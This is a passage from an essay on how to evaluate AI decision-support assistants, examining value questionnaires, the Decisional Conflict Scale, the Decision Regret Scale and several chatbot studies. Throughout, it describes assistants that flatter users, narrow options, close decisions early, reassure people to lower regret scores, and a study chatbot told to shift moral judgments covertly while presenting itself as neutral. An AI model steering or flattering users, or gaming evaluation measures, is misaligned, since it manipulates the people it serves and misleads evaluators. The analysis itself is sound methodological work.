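On a six-point scale, the AI's answers fell within one point of the participant's own 63.6% of the time and matched them exactly 30.1% of the time. Two people answering at random would land within one point of each other 44% of the time and agree exactly 17% of the time, so those figures need a correction for chance. Yun and colleagues also report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It was 0.48 for humility, 0.41 for achievement, and lower for the other values.

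In an interview, participants saw two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own answers and which from the AI. Fifteen preferred the chart from their own answers, and five preferred the AI's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the survey questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle, and that she might be more opinionated if she took the survey again.

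Participants could then read the AI's reasoning for each answer, and they reacted differently when it contradicted them. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The AI had rated it 2 because the subject never came up in the chats, and had written in his voice that he didn't really think about it. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues count this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, because the AI had treated his silence on the subject as indifference and its fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer. A woman had rated care for nature 5, and the AI had rated it 2. She maintained that she cared but conceded that she did little about it. A third participant had rated nature 6, and the AI had again rated it 2. He thought it had missed something obvious, because he had talked to it about meditation.

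The woman may well have learned something about herself, while the first man may have picked up a belief about himself from a gap in the data. If both had retaken the questionnaire that afternoon with lower scores, the two changes would have looked the same.

A later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), reports that some participants revised their understanding of themselves on the spot. It uses the term "weaponized empathy" for a design that persuades people through the same memory and personalisation that make an assistant seem understanding. The evidence that participants' values changed is weak, though. The researchers recruited through their own networks, had no comparison group and did not repeat the questionnaire, so they cannot say how many people would have changed their answers, or for how long. The interviews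 do show that an AI's description can make some people doubt what they had said about themselves, so a questionnaire given after such a session is hard to trust.

### Asking about values first

The obvious remedy is to ask people about their values before they use the assistant. In *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish trial, researchers measured knowledge and attitudes before and after people used the aid. They reported the scores as numbers and did not combine them into one verdict on informed choice, because other researchers had questioned arbitrary cut-offs. To measure behaviour, they used the national screening database rather than self-reports to see who had returned a sample within 90 days. The protocol for *The LEAD trial*, also Danish, sets out the same measurements.

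In the example of the 100 job offers, 60% of the flatterer's users have plans that match the values they stated at the start, both before and after the conversation, so the apparent gain disappears. A second assistant might leave everyone's values unchanged but help 25 people see that their plans conflict with those values. Twenty who put family first then decide to decline, and five who put career first decide to accept. This assistant also ends with 85 matches, but all 85 plans match the values people stated at the start. An evaluator who asked about values only at the end would give the two assistants the same score.

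Measuring values at baseline also catches an assistant that steers both a user's values and her choice. If it persuades a user who put family first and meant to decline that career matters more and she should go, her choice will match her final values but not her starting ones. The baseline measure would not catch an assistant that pushed her in a direction her starting values already favoured, so an evaluator also needs to report changes in choices. The evaluator should compare both kinds of change with those in a group that had no assistant, since people's answers change anyway.

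Someone other than the assistant should ask the questions before and after the conversation. A user who has spent an evening telling a sympathetic chatbot that she is ambitious may not want to contradict herself to it an hour later. The assistant also shouldn't see the baseline answers, because it could then tell her which option fits them. But a separate interviewer can't remove influence the assistant has already had. The man who came to doubt that he cared about his country's security would have expressed that doubt to any interviewer.

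The drawback is that an honest change of mind counts as a mismatch, and the first answer may be exactly what reflection ought to correct. The participant who misread the survey questions had a faulty baseline before anyone tried to influence her. Blair and colleagues designed their dialogue system to allow for such changes. A user whose idea of "respectful" behaviour shifts goes back and comments on the examples again. The woman with the job offer might rank her partner's wishes low at first because she takes them for ordinary reluctance to move. Then she learns how ill his father is, ranks his wishes first and stays. The careful helper scores lower as a result, because her choice doesn't match her first ranking.

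An evaluator can recover part of this by recording why each person's values changed. The woman can point to a checkable fact that she hadn't known. The man in the interview had only read a description of himself and had learned nothing new about his country. This distinction is helpful but not decisive, because a steerer can choose which true facts to bring up, and people sometimes change their values for good reasons without learning any new facts.

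The baseline also deserves more weight when the question is about something familiar. The woman has lived with her partner for years, so an evaluator should be suspicious if, after one evening with an assistant, she says he matters less than she had thought. But she has never lived in a city where she knew nobody, so her first answer about how much that would bother her is mostly a guess.

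## The Decisional Conflict Scale: whether feeling certain shows a good decision

Asking people how they feel about a decision is much simpler than scoring how well it fits their values. The usual questionnaire for this is the Decisional Conflict Scale, introduced in *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (O'Connor, 1995). A review of its first two decades, *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (2019), covered 394 articles, and most of the studies used the scale to evaluate decision support.

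Respondents first say which option they prefer, or that they are unsure. They then rate 16 statements from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The woman with the job offer might answer like this before she talks to an assistant:

| Subscale | What the statements cover | Her answers | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Knows the options, their benefits, their risks | 1, 1, 2 | 33.3 |
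| Values clarity | Clear which benefits matter most, which risks do, and which of the two matter more | 1, 2, 3 | 50.0 |
| Support | Has enough support, no pressure from others, enough advice | 1, 3, 1 | 41.7 |
| Uncertainty | Clear about the best choice, feels sure, finds the decision easy | 2, 3, 4 | 75.0 |
| Effective decision | Choice is informed, shows what matters, will last, satisfies her | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 37.5 |

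Her answers add up to 30, so her total is

25 × (30 / 16) = 46.9

A score of 0 means no conflict and 100 means extreme conflict. According to the scale's *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993, updated 2010), people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while people who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about acting. Someone who marks "agree" for every statement scores 25. Someone who marks "agree" for half and "neither agree nor disagree" for the rest scores 37.5.

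Suppose the flattering assistant spends the evening praising her judgment, and she now strongly agrees with all seven statements about uncertainty and effective decisions. Her sum falls from 30 to 15, which lowers her score to 23.4. It has crossed both thresholds, although her answers about information, values and support are the same as before.

In the current version of the scale, agreeing with a statement always lowers the score, so a user who agrees with everything because she is in a good mood will seem to have little conflict. In the original version, which UC San Diego's *Decisional Conflict Scale* page reproduces, agreeing with some statements, such as one about feeling pressure from others, raised the score.

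### The case for the scale

O'Connor tested the scale on 909 people who were deciding about a flu vaccine or breast cancer screening. Some of them filled it in again two weeks later, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. People who firmly intended to accept or decline had less conflict than those who were uncertain, and people who had accepted or refused the vaccine had less than those who had put off deciding. In the scale's manual, O'Connor reports that the gap between people who decide and people who delay is 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, which is moderate to large.

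Delay can do harm. The woman's job offer will expire, and if she spends three weeks unable to decide, she may lose it without having turned it down. A measure that identifies people who are stuck on a decision is useful to anyone trying to help them.

Scores on the scale also fell by 0.4 to 1.2 standard deviations in studies that measured people before and after decision support. Scores differed less between one kind of support and another, by 0.2 to 0.3 for the total score.

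This evidence shows that the scale measures whether people have settled on a decision, not whether they decided well. O'Connor found only a weak correlation between conflict and scores on a knowledge test (−0.16), so one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. Carrying out a decision doesn't show that it was made carefully either, since a person can accept a job on impulse or after a month of thought.

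The manual also cites an unpublished master's thesis which found that for every extra unit of conflict, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds and five times more likely to express regret. A unit is probably one step on the five-point scale, or 25 points out of 100, but the 59-fold figure is still surprisingly large and needs published confirmation.

Results from SURE, a four-question version of the scale, suggest that even the link between scores and having made a choice is inconsistent. Among 1,474 patients, 96% of those who answered yes to all four questions had made a choice, compared with 66% of those who answered yes to three. Below three the pattern disappears, and 65% of patients with no yeses had made a choice, although there were only 20 of them. These results give little support for precise cut-offs, yet *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts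 of patients with advanced cancer* treats a score of 37.5 as a sign of "clinically significant" conflict.

### Whether an aid should reduce conflict at all

In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) call the goal of reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" and propose dropping it. A hard choice may rightly feel hard, and removing that feeling does not make the choice itself any easier.

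O'Connor's own account of conflict gives this objection some support. She writes in her manual that conflict is more likely when the stakes are high, when a person must give up one valued thing for another, and when that person expects to miss the good parts of the rejected option. All three apply to the woman. If she strongly agreed that "this decision is easy for me to make", one could reasonably wonder whether she had forgotten to consider her partner's father.

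Defenders of the scale can reply that O'Connor separates the difficulty of the decision from causes that an aid can address, such as feeling uninformed or being unclear about one's values. The woman could learn everything relevant, know exactly what she cares about, and still be torn. The subscales for those two causes measure something other than comfort, and the Cochrane review reports them separately.

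There is evidence that people can score differently on different subscales. The 45 or so patients in the advanced cancer study averaged 37.3 on uncertainty but 22.9 on values clarity, so many of them seem to have known what mattered to them better than they knew what to do. In *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, people in Hong Kong were choosing between face-to-face and internet-based treatment for depression. Conflict fell in both groups and fell further with the aid, but the extra drop was significant only on the informed, support and effective decision subscales, not on uncertainty.

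The reply is right that these subscales contain information the total score doesn't show, but they still record what people believe about themselves. In the SURE results, 96% of patients with prostate cancer said they knew the benefits and risks of each option, but Sepucha and colleagues found no correlation between feeling informed and answering factual questions correctly. An evaluator can check the informed subscale against a knowledge test. The values clarity subscale has no similar check, and an assistant that tells a user what she obviously cares about will probably improve her score on that subscale.

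Nelson and colleagues' proposal also allows an evaluator to measure decisional conflict and learn from it without treating a lower score as a better result.

### How an assistant closes a decision too early

Premature closure reduces conflict very efficiently, because considerations that a person never thinks about cannot trouble her.

An assistant can cause it most simply by agreeing with the user, as the flattering assistant does. It can also narrow the options. If the assistant tells the woman that her choice is whether to accept or decline, she may never think of asking for three days a week of remote work, and she will more readily agree that she knows which options are available.

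Summarising too early is harder to notice. Ten minutes in, the assistant writes that she seems to be someone who values growth and is ready for a change. Nothing in the summary is false, but it leaves out whatever she has not mentioned yet, and she now has to complicate a neat account of herself to bring up her partner's father. A friend can also summarise too early, but few friends offer a polished summary every time she pauses.

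### Kidney care: a narrower choice that felt just as settled

*Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* shows how narrowing the options can affect the score. The patients were in Singapore, aged 70 or over, and had kidney failure. Dialysis offers limited benefits to many people of that age, and conservative management, which treats symptoms without dialysis, is a serious alternative. The usual counselling materials concentrated on two kinds of dialysis and on transplants. The web-based aid compared dialysis with conservative management, gave personal survival estimates and included an exercise on what mattered most to the patient.

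In the dialysis study described earlier, total conflict fell steeply with or without the aid, and the aid made no difference after adjustment. But patients with the aid scored about 6.5 points worse on the uncertainty subscale (interval 1.8 to 11.2). The researchers suggest that patients without the aid may have focused on which kind of dialysis to have, a narrower and more familiar choice that could feel less conflicting.

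Six months later, patients who had used the aid were less likely to have started dialysis, although the interval for this difference only just excluded no effect. An evaluator who looked only at total conflict scores would have concluded that the aid added nothing, even though it had presented an important option and may have changed patients' treatment. The evidence is weak because the researchers recruited one group after the other instead of randomising, and only 23 patients used the aid.

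The family caregivers' scores are odder. Average conflict among the 13 caregivers with the aid fell from 55 to 1.15, which is equivalent to each of them moving only about one step away from "strongly agree" on one statement in the whole questionnaire. Most were helping to decide on treatment for an elderly parent with failing kidneys, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them found this easy. Relief after a good counselling session may explain part of the result, and politeness may too, since a research coordinator helped some participants with the survey.

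### A chatbot that recommended the test

The pilot trial in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* randomised cancer survivors to a chatbot or to a letter advising them to book genetic counselling. The chatbot used GPT-4 and clinician-vetted information, and it could arrange a genetic test. After six months, the average decisional conflict score was 33.37 among the 15 people with the chatbot and 53.25 among the 13 with the letter. The trial was underpowered. The researchers also did not measure conflict at the start, so some of the gap could have been there already.

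Eleven people in the chatbot group had the test, compared with one in the letter group, and none of the eleven received a clearly bad result. The researchers say these generally reassuring results probably contributed to the chatbot group's lower conflict, and that some people in the letter group may still have been deciding. The difference in conflict may therefore reflect good news and having already decided more than any help the chatbot gave with thinking.

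Alex also told people that testing was "highly recommended". National guidelines recommend it for these patients, so the advice was defensible, but giving it makes Alex a poor model of a reflection aid. Some people who tried an early version found it too forceful, so the developers added an option for users who wanted more time. We would expect a persuasive recommendation to produce low conflict whether or not the recommendation was good.

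### Conversations with a future self

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues studied decisions much closer to the woman's. They asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name a real decision they were unsure about and two options, A and B. Most of the decisions concerned education, work or moving. The system then created a version of the participant 30 years older, with an aged face, a cloned voice and a life story written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants talked to their future selves for about seven to ten minutes.

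The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group thought the decision over as they normally would. A second group met a future self who had chosen option A, and a third met one who had chosen option B. The fourth group met both, and the fifth met both plus a future self who had chosen option C, which the system invented from the participant's goals and values. The researchers designed each future self to describe a life that had turned out well.

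Decisional conflict fell significantly only in the group that met the option B self, from 3.68 to 3.52. If the researchers used the usual one-to-five scoring, that is a drop of four points on a 0-to-100 scale. The changes did not differ significantly between the five groups, so the drop in one group could easily be due to chance.

Choices changed much more. In the group that met both selves, 34.2% switched between A and B, compared with 10.8% of those who thought alone. In the group that met three selves, 20.0% chose a new option, compared with 2.7%. Meeting only one self also seemed to shift people toward that self's choice, but this evidence was only marginally significant. After meeting the A self, 18.4% (about seven people) switched to A, compared with 8.1% (about three people) in the comparison group.

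An evaluator who looked only at the conflict scores would have missed all this. The switches are hard to interpret because an invented option might be just what a participant needed, or it might appeal mainly because a contented older person with her own face recommended it. People who switched also reported weaker intentions to follow through, which could mean healthy caution or a preference that did not yet feel like theirs.

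### When conflict goes up

If the careful helper works as intended, the woman's conflict may rise during the first session. She came in thinking about salary, and now she is thinking about her partner's father and a plan for remote work. She may score worse on the informed subscale because she has discovered how much she does not know. But a rise could also mean that the assistant has given her so much to consider that she is less able to decide than before. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, and the review of the scale's use found that most studies did not report when in the decision process they had measured conflict.

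Repeated measurement helps, as these invented scores show:

| What happened | Before | Same evening | One week later | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful doubt | 47 | 55 | 40 | 24 |
| Confusion | 47 | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| Premature closure | 47 | 23 | 38 | 45 |

On the first evening, the user with useful doubts and the confused user look identical, and the user who decided too soon looks best. Later, the doubtful user has called the employer, talked to her partner and made up her mind, while the confused user is still confused. The third user's doubts return when she starts looking at flats.

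Real scores will be less clear-cut than these. A user who decided too early might sign the contract the next morning and stay content. Conflict also often falls with time whatever an assistant does, so the evaluator needs a randomised comparison group measured on the same days. The evaluator also has to total the same statements each time. *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* explains that the four statements about effective decisions are for people who have already decided. Leaving them out would raise the woman's first score from 46.9 to 50 without any change in how she felt.

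It would also help to ask the user how far along she is in deciding. *A decision aid to assist decisions on disclosure of mental health status*, a trial protocol about whether to tell an employer about a mental health problem, pairs the conflict scale with a single question on this. Its six answers range from not having started to think about the choices to having decided and being unlikely to change. If a user moves from the first answer to the last in one evening and her knowledge score has not changed, the evaluator should read the transcript.

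The evaluator could also ask the woman what is making the decision hard. An answer like "I need to know how long his father can manage alone" gives her something to find out, while "I don't know what I think any more" suggests that the assistant has made things worse.

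## The Decision Regret Scale: whether regret shows a bad decision

Suppose the woman took the job and moved. A year later, an evaluator could simply ask whether she regrets it. The usual questionnaire is the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. It has five statements, which people answer from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers reverse the answers to the two unfavourable statements, convert every answer to a score from 0 to 100, and take the average. Her answers might look like this:

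| Statement, in short | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| She regrets the choice | 4 (disagree) | 25 |
| She would choose the same again | 3 (neither) | 50 |
| The choice did her a lot of harm | 4 (disagree) | 25 |
| The decision was wise | 2 (agree) | 25 |

Her regret score is 30.

Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn separate three things she might regret. She might regret the outcome, because the firm closed her department in the spring. She might regret the option, and wish she had stayed, whatever the firm did. Or she might regret how she decided, because she never asked her partner what a year apart would be like. A reflection aid has most influence over how she decides, but none of the five statements is directly about that. One is about harm, two are about the option, and the other two, which use the words "right" and "wise", could be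 about the outcome, the option or how she decided.

### Little regret to remove

Most patients report little regret. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (2016), a systematic review led by Becerra-Pérez, covered 59 studies. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 34.5, with a mean of 16.5 and a median of 14.3. A patient who gives the milder favourable answer to all five statements scores 25, so the typical patient is more positive than that.

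An aid therefore can't lower the typical average by more than 16.5 points, and much of that is the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", which may reflect a person's temperament more than the decision. A realistic benefit would be a few points at most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop, a trial would need about 900 people in each arm if the standard deviation is 15, or about 1,500 if it is 19.6, as in the Canadian survey of people with chronic pain. The 22 trials behind Cochrane's finding of no clear effect on regret averaged about 170 people each.

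Counting people with serious regret may not solve this, because the count depends on the threshold. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* set "important" regret at 25, and half of the respondents reached that level. Yet a person scores 25 if she agrees that her decision was right and wise and that she would make it again, and disagrees that she regrets it or that it harmed her, which few people would call regret.

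### Judging a choice by how it turned out

The systematic review found that bad health outcomes were among the predictors of regret. Some patients with bad outcomes may have chosen badly, but others will have chosen well and been unlucky, and there is good evidence that people find it hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a list of medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. Bypass surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read two versions of the case, placed far apart in the questionnaire, one in which the man survived and one in which he died. They rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and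 inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when he survived and −0.05 when he died.

The students knew the odds, so the result was no evidence of whether operating had been sensible. Across seven pairs of cases, their ratings were still an average of 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, although those seven also showed the bias.

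Students judging the medical cases might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could choose between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, even though he received $200 either way.

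In the last of the five experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing for both of them which deck to draw a card from, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. When the classmate began with the unknown deck, switched to the ordinary one and won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate made the same choices but lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The losing classmate had reasoned better, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck was a reason to switch. The winning classmate switched despite drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay.

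The cause is less clear. Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a choice, but they found signs of this in only some of their cases, and the shift in attention could not explain the whole effect.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most of these participants, unlike the students, thought outcomes should count, but the bias also appeared among the 44 who thought outcomes should not.

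Participants in these experiments judged other people's decisions, and Baron and Hershey say they did not test whether people judge their own decisions the same way. Remembering what she knew when she accepted the offer might protect the woman from the bias, but having to live with the result might make it worse.

### Luck, and the options people choose

Two people choose the same operation, which succeeds 80% of the time. They have the same information and the same priorities, and both think it over carefully. The first recovers and has a regret score of 10. The second is unlucky and scores 50. The 40-point gap between them is entirely luck. If everyone who has this operation responds like one of these two, the average will be

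(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 50) = 18

even though nobody decided badly.

Randomisation helps with this because, if everyone in both arms of a trial has the operation, each arm should have about the same share of failures. Luck can still matter in a small trial. With 50 people in each arm, one arm might have 7 failures and the other 13, which would make their average regret scores 15.6 and 20.4. A gap of at least six failures would occur in about one trial in six. With 1,000 people in each arm, luck would usually move the averages apart by less than a point.

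A larger trial doesn't help if the aid changes which options people choose. Suppose the alternative to surgery is physiotherapy, and everybody who chooses it ends up with a regret score of 12. Physiotherapy helps the knee less than surgery does, but it doesn't involve an operation that can fail on a particular day.

| Group | Share choosing the operation | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30% | 13.8 |
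| Aid that leads more people to operate | 60% | 15.6 |
| Aid that frightens people away from surgery | 10% | 12.6 |

The aid that frightens people has the best score, lowering regret by 1.2 points, about as much as the small and uncertain average drop in the Cochrane trials. The other aid raises regret, although it may have shown many people that an operation with a one-in-five failure rate was worth the risk to them. Recruiting more people would make the estimates of these differences more precise, but the differences would still be misleading.

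Regret can depend on which option people choose. Kuraoka and Nakayama (2017), in *Factors influencing decision regret regarding placement of a PEG among substitute decision-makers*, followed 45 people in Japan who had to decide whether an older relative should have a feeding tube. All had received the same decision aid. Six months later, average regret was 38.2 among those who had agreed to a tube and 24.8 among those who had not. If those averages stayed the same, an aid that led 20 more people in every 100 to choose a tube would raise average regret by 2.7 points.

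The two groups may have differed in other ways, since the relatives weren't randomly assigned to a choice. Physicians had recommended the feeding tube to 18 of the 20 families who chose it, but to only 7 of the 25 who decided against it. Kuraoka and Nakayama think some families may have felt pressured. If so, part of the regret reflects how they made the decision. Regret also differed little between families whose relative died and families whose relative survived, so even a very bad outcome doesn't always increase regret.

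The cancer chatbot pilot had both problems, because its users had many more genetic tests than the comparison group and most of the results were reassuring.

### Regret after a choice one still believes in

Regret can also follow a choice that the person still thinks was right. Nelson and colleagues had questioned the goal of reducing decisional conflict, and ten years later Vickers (2017), in *Decisional conflict, regret and the burden of rational decision-making*, extended the criticism to regret with a moral dilemma. A traveller in the jungle comes across soldiers about to execute some villagers. The officer offers to spare the others if the traveller kills one of them. The traveller could accept, believe for the rest of her life that she had to, and never stop regretting it.

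Vickers uses the argument to criticize trials that count less conflict and less regret as success. Treatment choices are rarely as terrible as the one in the jungle, but many have the same structure. The woman may believe that moving was right and still regret being 300 miles away when her partner's father died.

The scale handles such a person badly. Suppose the traveller strongly agrees that the decision was right and wise and that she would make it again, and also strongly agrees that she regrets it and that it did her a lot of harm. Her score is

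(0 + 0 + 0 + 100 + 100) / 5 = 40

This score is far above the typical average, even though her opinion of the decision could not be higher. An evaluator would at least see the difference by reporting the five answers separately.

Experiments give the argument some support. In four studies of moral dilemmas, people who accepted a harm to prevent a greater one felt much more emotional regret than people who refused. They had somewhat fewer thoughts about how the decision might have gone differently, though the evidence for that was weaker. Most of these choices were imagined. In *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons*, 14 of 20 surgeons who had served in Afghanistan or Iraq described second-guessing or regretting decisions that the war had forced on them, such as giving only morphine to casualties they could have treated at home. Some also doubted their own abilities,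 so their regret was not always about choices they were sure of.

People can also make a bad decision and not regret it. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* discusses the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's example of a girl who has a child when she is too young to look after it. She loves the child and cannot wish that she had chosen otherwise, but this does not make her decision a good one. Similarly, the woman who moved may meet her closest friends in the new city and be unable to wish that she had stayed, even if she thought about the offer for only ten minutes.

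### How an assistant could lower regret without helping

The easiest way to lower regret is to reassure people afterwards. Advisory Board (2020) summarises advice from the physician Dhruv Khullar, who describes a woman who felt guilty for not taking her husband to hospital sooner when he had a stroke. Khullar suggests that doctors give patients and families room to talk about regret, and tell them that they probably made the best decision they could with what they knew. This is kind and often true, but an assistant could send the same message to every user a week before the follow-up survey, including those who had ignored an obvious warning. That would lower regret without changing the quality of any decision.

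An assistant could also reduce regret by not mentioning alternatives. *Choice begets regret*, a forum post, uses a definition from decision theory, in which regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen. Minimising regret is the same as maximising value when the options are fixed, but not when the assistant controls which options a person knows about. Suppose moving is worth 70 to the woman, staying is worth 60, and moving with three days a week of remote work is worth 85. If she never hears of the remote arrangement, she moves and has nothing to regret. If she learns of it a month after signing, her life is no worse, but she now has 15 points of regret. Felt regret is less tidy than this definition, but the roulette experiment also suggests that knowing about a better forgone result makes a choice look worse.

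Finally, an assistant could lower regret scores by favouring conventional choices. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm and writing a report that the client disliked. In each version, they had asked either a senior analyst or an AI tool for help, and had seen which of the two their colleagues or manager normally used. On the Decision Regret Scale, people reported more regret when they had gone against the usual practice, even though the outcome was the same in every version. They also regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, but the difference was smaller when using AI was normal.

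The participants imagined regret about a small choice that they did not make themselves. Still, the result suggests how an assistant trained to reduce regret could become too cautious. If most of the woman's friends have stayed near their families, she will regret a failed move more than a disappointing decade at home. The assistant could therefore learn to recommend staying, or to dwell on what might go wrong, even if nobody intended it to discourage users from moving.

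### Measuring earlier, adjusting for the result, or asking about the process

Researchers can avoid outcome luck by measuring regret before the result is known. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, gave patients the scale two weeks after a consultation, which is too early to know how many decisions will turn out. The woman could answer after signing the contract but before moving. At that point the question about harm makes little sense, and the other four questions mostly measure how confident she is in her choice. In that study, patients who had felt conflicted in the consultation reported more regret. Early regret may therefore repeat much of what the Decisional Conflict Scale already measures, and a flattering assistant would do well on both.

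Measuring regret later doesn't solve the problem either. *Response re* (Vickers, 2017) answers two critics who argued that decisional conflict is a poor outcome measure only when researchers measure it in the short term. Waiting to measure regret allows more time for false confidence to fade, but also for luck to affect how the decision turns out, and the traveller in the jungle may still regret her choice however long researchers wait.

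A second remedy is to adjust for the result, such as by comparing regret only among people whose operations succeeded. In the invented example of knee surgery, this would remove the misleading differences, because everybody whose operation succeeded had the same regret score. In a real trial, however, the aid influences who has surgery, so the patients whose operations succeed may differ between the arms, and comparing them gives up the main advantage of randomisation. The adjustment can also hide a real benefit. If an aid helps a frail patient see that surgery is likely to fail for her, her better result is partly due to the aid, and the adjustment would remove that effect from the comparison.

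It is also hard to define success for the woman. She might have a higher salary, a longer commute and a lonelier partner. If the evaluator asks her how well the move went, her regret will affect her answer. It would be safer to report how many people chose each option, how each option turned out, how much regret followed, and the unadjusted difference between the arms.

The third remedy is to ask only about the process, such as whether she wishes she had thought longer or talked to more people. This comes closest to what a reflection aid should improve, but rewording the question doesn't remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey told participants to rate the quality of thinking, but the outcome still affected their ratings. She may decide that she was careless if her new employer has collapsed, or remember a hasty decision as bold if she has just been promoted.

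It would help to ask her more specifically what she knows now that she could have found out before deciding. If she says the firm lost its biggest client in a lawsuit nobody saw coming, that was bad luck. But if she says two former employees would have told her the promotion was never real, she missed something a good assistant might have prompted her to check. An evaluator can compare her answer with the transcript of the original conversation. Better still, someone who doesn't know how the move turned out could judge from the transcript whether she had considered what she could have known at the time.

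## Two chatbot experiments on values: whether a lasting preference is a better one

An evaluator who distrusts regret as a measure could check whether a preference lasts. If the woman wants the job after an evening with the assistant and still wants it a month later, her preference was probably more than a passing mood. Two experiments from 2026 show why this is weak evidence that the assistant helped. In one, chatbots told to recommend nothing changed what people said they valued, but the change had faded by the next task. In the other, a chatbot told to change people's moral judgments did so, and the change was still present two weeks later.

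### A thinking partner and a persuader

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas from Reddit. One dilemma, much like the woman's, was whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. The others concerned a teenager whose stepfather wanted him to study law and a 23-year-old about to move away from a family that depended on him. After advising on each dilemma, participants answered a different third of the 57-item values questionnaire from the study of the AI companion "Day".

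Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The instructions described the chatbot as a "thinking partner", "never telling them what to recommend", and did not mention any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

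The main outcome was personal focus:

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (such as achievement), CO is conservation (such as security and tradition) and ST is self-transcendence (such as concern for others). Each multiplier is the number of questions about that value. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, so rating everything highly doesn't raise a person's score. A score of zero means the person gives equal weight to personal and social values.

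After the conversation, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the reading group, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect). The three chatbots did not differ detectably from one another. By the next task, the chatbot groups' differences from the reading group were close to zero.

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Ratings for concern for others barely changed before the adjustment for each person's average, so participants had not become callous. Their ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the effect.

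The chatbots' effect faded less than the narrowing gap between the groups suggests. Between the second and third tasks, the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the reading group's rose by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing came from the readers. The third questionnaire also followed a new dilemma. Rahman and colleagues did not return to the one people had discussed, so any effect on their view of it could have lasted. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think might explain part of the shift. Even a ten-minute shift could matter if the woman emails her acceptance in that time.

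In the second experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that deliberately tried to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time 14 to 16 days later.

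The persuader tried to make the person more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and more severe if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". It was instructed never to reveal the direction and to ask about things the person might have neglected, such as the manager's motives or the harm to other staff. A user could easily have mistaken it for a reflection aid. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

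When the chatbot urged leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it urged severity, which it did with fewer people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later.

Teng and colleagues also calculated a persuasion index, which is the change in a rating as a share of the first rating, counted as positive if it went in the direction the chatbot promoted. For example, a fall from 8 to 6 scores 0.25 if the chatbot promoted leniency. The index averaged 0.087 right after the conversation, against −0.020 for the neutral chats, and 0.158 after two weeks, against 0.030. The researchers describe the effect as growing stronger, but the ratings themselves did not change significantly between the conversation and the follow-up.

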